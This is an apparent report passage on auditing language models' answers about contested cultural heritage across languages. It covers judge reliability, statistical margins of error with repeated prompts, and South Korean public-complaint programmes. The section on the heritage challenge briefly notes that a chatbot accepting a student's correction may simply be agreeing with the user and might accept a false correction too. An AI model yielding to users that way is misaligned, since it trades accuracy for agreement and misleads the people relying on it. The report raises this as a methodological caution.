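Erasure is so rare that two coders who mostly answered "not an erasure" would agree about 92.5% of the time by chance. The observed agreement was 97%, which is 4.5 of the 7.5 percentage points possible above chance and gives a kappa of 0.60. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns that raw agreement looks impressive when nearly every answer gets the same label. An audit should report both raw agreement and kappa.

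Because the coders often disagreed over "partial" and "contested", Guey and colleagues treat the full scale as exploratory and rely on the simpler decisions.

The 98.4% figure probably overstates how well this would work for food. An answer that contains the name "Popov" almost certainly names him as a claimant, but "people in Korea and China eat kimchi" mentions China without naming it as a source. The rubric should count a country only if the answer presents it as the origin or rightful holder.

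Simple name-matching software isn't a safe substitute for a model. In Żatuchin's study, the software that matched names against a list of professionals missed every name beginning with a letter such as Ž, and it gave a score of zero to one car salesperson whom the models had named in 19 answers.

Ideally, the coder wouldn't see the language of the question, because it might be biased towards judging that Russian answers favour Russia. Translating all the answers into one language first would hide the original language, but would introduce some errors.

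### Why people still have to check

Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Guey and colleagues have not yet compared their model coders with human coders, and they call this the most important next step. Research on model coders, usually called "judges", suggests that the comparison is worth making.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, reports that the average agreement across 25 languages was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An inconsistent judge can make an audit show a difference between languages that isn't in the audited model's answers. The survey also found that some papers compared their judge's verdicts with people's only in English,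 where the judge was least likely to fail.

Judges often miss cultural mistakes. In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers marked errors in stories, ideas and advice that models had written for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. No judge found more than 48% of these errors. Many were subtle, such as a scent that suggests funerals to Indonesians, so judges should do better at finding a country's name. The result is more relevant to factual accuracy and emphasis, where the coder has to understand what the answer implies.

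A judge may also be biased for or against particular countries. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from their judge, the share of one-sided pairs that it scored as favouring South Korea fell from 84% to 65%. The experiment can't show whether hiding the names removed bias or kept the judge from using relevant knowledge about the countries. Hiding names would help less with heritage questions, because a word like "kimchi" reveals the countries.

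Getting more ratings from the same model judge doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one of its tests, ten ratings from one model were worth fewer than two independent ratings because the model repeated its mistakes.

A practical compromise is to have native speakers code about 200 answers in each language without seeing the model's codes. Half could be sampled at random and the rest drawn from rare categories such as erasure. The survey advises researchers to document who the coders are, which matters even more when coders may favour one side of the dispute. For kimchi, a South Korean and an ethnic Korean from north-eastern China could both code the Korean answers. If they disagree with each other as often as with the model, the rubric is probably the problem.

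### How wide is the margin of error?

Suppose an audit asks one model about borscht with 40 differently worded prompts, five times each, in Ukrainian and in English. That gives 200 answers per language. The model names Ukraine in 85% of the Ukrainian answers and 60% of the English ones, a gap of 25 points. If every answer were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.084

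That is about 8 points, so the true gap would probably be between 17 and 33 points.

But five answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so they contain less information than answers to five different prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

design effect = 1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation between repeats

effective sample size = number of answers ÷ design effect

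If the correlation is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 200 answers are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. The margin grows to about 15 points, so the true gap could be between 10 and 40 points. That range is still clearly above zero, but a measured gap of 12 points would no longer be convincing.

More repeats barely help, while more prompts help a lot. These are the margins for the same two percentages and the same correlation:

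| Prompts | Repeats | Answers per language | Effective sample size | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 19 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 59 | 15 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 66 | 15 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 125 | 11 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 8 |

This is why the plan above has many disputes and only two repeats. The team still needs the repeats to tell how much the model's answers vary by chance.

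The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, and nobody has published a measured value for heritage questions. Żatuchin measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt from four models, which reduced 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. Repeated answers from a single model are probably more strongly correlated.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating the margin of error from grouped answers. A simpler method is to average the repeats for each prompt and treat the 40 averages as the data. If the prompts are the same in both languages, a team can calculate the gap between them for each prompt and see how much the gaps vary, which usually gives a narrower margin.

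*GYROval* (2026) calls it a key statistical error to pool repeated answers as if they were independent. It also cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which corrections for grouping tend to make the margin of error too small. The borscht example has 40 groups, so even the 15-point margin may be slightly too small. Also, 40 wordings of one question show only how the model treats borscht. To draw conclusions about heritage in general, the team has to treat each dispute as one group, which is why there are 50 disputes.

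Published results can have the same problem. The interval for Popov's 37-point advantage runs from 34 to 39 points and appears to treat all the answers as independent. But the number of answers about the radio implies only 15 different prompts in Russian, each put to 11 models five times, so the true margin is probably several times wider. Popov's advantage would still be distinguishable from zero with a margin that wide, but Meucci's 6-point advantage might not be. The study's main estimate avoids this problem by grouping the answers by dispute.

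Showing that a model is consistent takes more data than detecting a large inconsistency. A developer's report of "no significant difference" between two languages is weak evidence if the test was small. With a margin of error of 15 points, for example, the real gap could be as large as 15 points even if the measured gap is zero. If the model names the claimant about 80% of the time, a team that measures no gap still needs nearly 500 effectively independent answers in each language to show that the real gap is below 5 points.

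### Audits driven by public complaints

South Korea has taken a different approach and asks the public to find errors. It has run at least four programmes of this kind:

| Programme | Organiser | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS: KOREA, since 2016 | Culture ministry | Officials verify it and ask the publisher for a correction |
| National Heritage AI Learning Challenge, July to August 2025 | National heritage agency | Students correct the chatbot themselves and submit the new answer |
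| AI fact-check campaign, December 2025 to January 2026 | Science ministry and AI Safety Research Institute | Experts verify it, and the AI company gets a recommendation |
| AI heritage ambassadors, two rounds, December 2025 to July 2026 | A national heritage institute and VANK, the civic group | Young volunteers publish material with the correct information |

The heritage challenge began with plain mistakes. The Asia Business Daily's *Correcting Inaccurate Historical Information in Generative AI* gives the example of a chatbot that said King Sejo created the Korean alphabet and based it on a script from China. According to the royal annals, which anyone can check, King Sejong created it in 1443.

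The attempt to fix the problem was weaker than the work that identified it. Students "trained" the chatbot by correcting it in conversation and then recorded its new answer. A chatbot that accepts a correction may just be agreeing with the user, and might have accepted a false one too. Another user starting a new conversation may still get the old answer unless the company later trains the model on such chats.

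The AI fact-check campaign had the best procedure of the four. People posted a screenshot of a wrong answer and sent in the link. The organisers tried to reproduce the answer before deciding whether it was an error, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Report 'AI Lies' and Receive a Gift Certificate* (2025). This step filters out faked screenshots and flukes. The campaign covered factual errors of every kind, in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok among others, and offered 200 gift certificates by lottery for valid reports. DeepSeek isn't among the examples in the article, although its answers about kimchi had started the public argument.

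The ambassadors found errors that few researchers would think to test for. In the second round, 76 of them noticed that AI drew the fountain at Deoksugung, a palace in Seoul, as a pond like the one at Changdeokgung, another palace (The Asia Business Daily, *Deoksugung Fountain Mistaken for Changdeokgung Pond?*). They responded with videos and other material, including a podcast about a royal tomb in Korean, English, Chinese and Spanish (정, 2026, *국가유산청 국립문화유산연구원, '글로벌 AI 문화유산 홍보대사 2기' 활동 성료*). Such material might improve later models if developers collect it, but nobody has measured whether it does.

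FACTS: KOREA is much older and larger, and mainly deals with foreign publishers, search engines, museums and online news. *Digital creators, gov't join forces to reclaim facts about Korea* (Park, 2026) reports that it had corrected more than 20,000 cases by July 2026. Only about 31% of its requests succeed. If both figures cover the same period, the ministry has sent roughly 65,000 requests. The low rate doesn't show who was right, because a museum may ignore a valid correction or reject a doubtful one.

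Auditors can find unexpected errors with little effort by reading complaints, but they can't tell from complaints how common those errors are. Nobody knows how many correct answers the ambassadors saw for each mistake, so a rise in reports could mean worse models or more volunteers. People also mostly complain about answers in languages they read. A Korean speaker who uses a chatbot only in Korean would never have seen DeepSeek's Chinese-language output about kimchi.

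### When a claimant is the referee

The organisers of all four programmes are Korean, and most are public bodies. This hardly matters for the Sejong error, since the evidence is public and no other nation claims the alphabet. But some linguists argue that a few of the letter shapes drew on 'Phags-pa, a script of the Mongol dynasty that ruled China. A volunteer looking for distortions might report an accurate answer that mentions this theory.

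The problem is greater when Korea is one of the claimants. A YouTuber who works with the culture ministry says that gimbap, rice rolled in seaweed, isn't "Korean sushi" but a completely distinct dish with its own history. That fairly describes how Koreans make and eat gimbap today, but its origin is disputed. Some food historians think it developed from Japanese rice rolls during Japan's colonial rule, while others trace it to older Korean ways of wrapping rice. A ministry that treats the Japanese account as an error is deciding a contested question in its own favour. Its officials may still be right, but readers abroad have good reason to check other sources.

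People are probably more likely to report errors that slight their own nation than errors that flatter it. A Korean volunteer who reads that kimchi came from China will probably complain. One who reads that Koreans were eating spicy kimchi 4,000 years ago probably won't, although this is also false. Suppose a model makes 50 errors that favour China and 50 that favour Korea. If only Koreans complain and the developer fixes 20 of the errors they report, the model makes fewer errors overall but now favours Korea, by 50 to 30. Fixing only reported errors would therefore favour nations with organised campaigns over peoples that have none, such as the Gagauz.

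Similar campaigns in China or Japan would restore some balance between those countries, but wouldn't help peoples without a state or a budget. It would help more if developers treated complaints as suggestions for test questions. If someone reports that a model called a Korean dish Chinese, the developer can add that dish to its audit, along with one the model might wrongly call Korean, and ask about both in Korean, Chinese and a third language. Historians from both countries would check the notes. The Korean programmes could make this easier by publishing every complaint with its evidence, including the complaints they reject.
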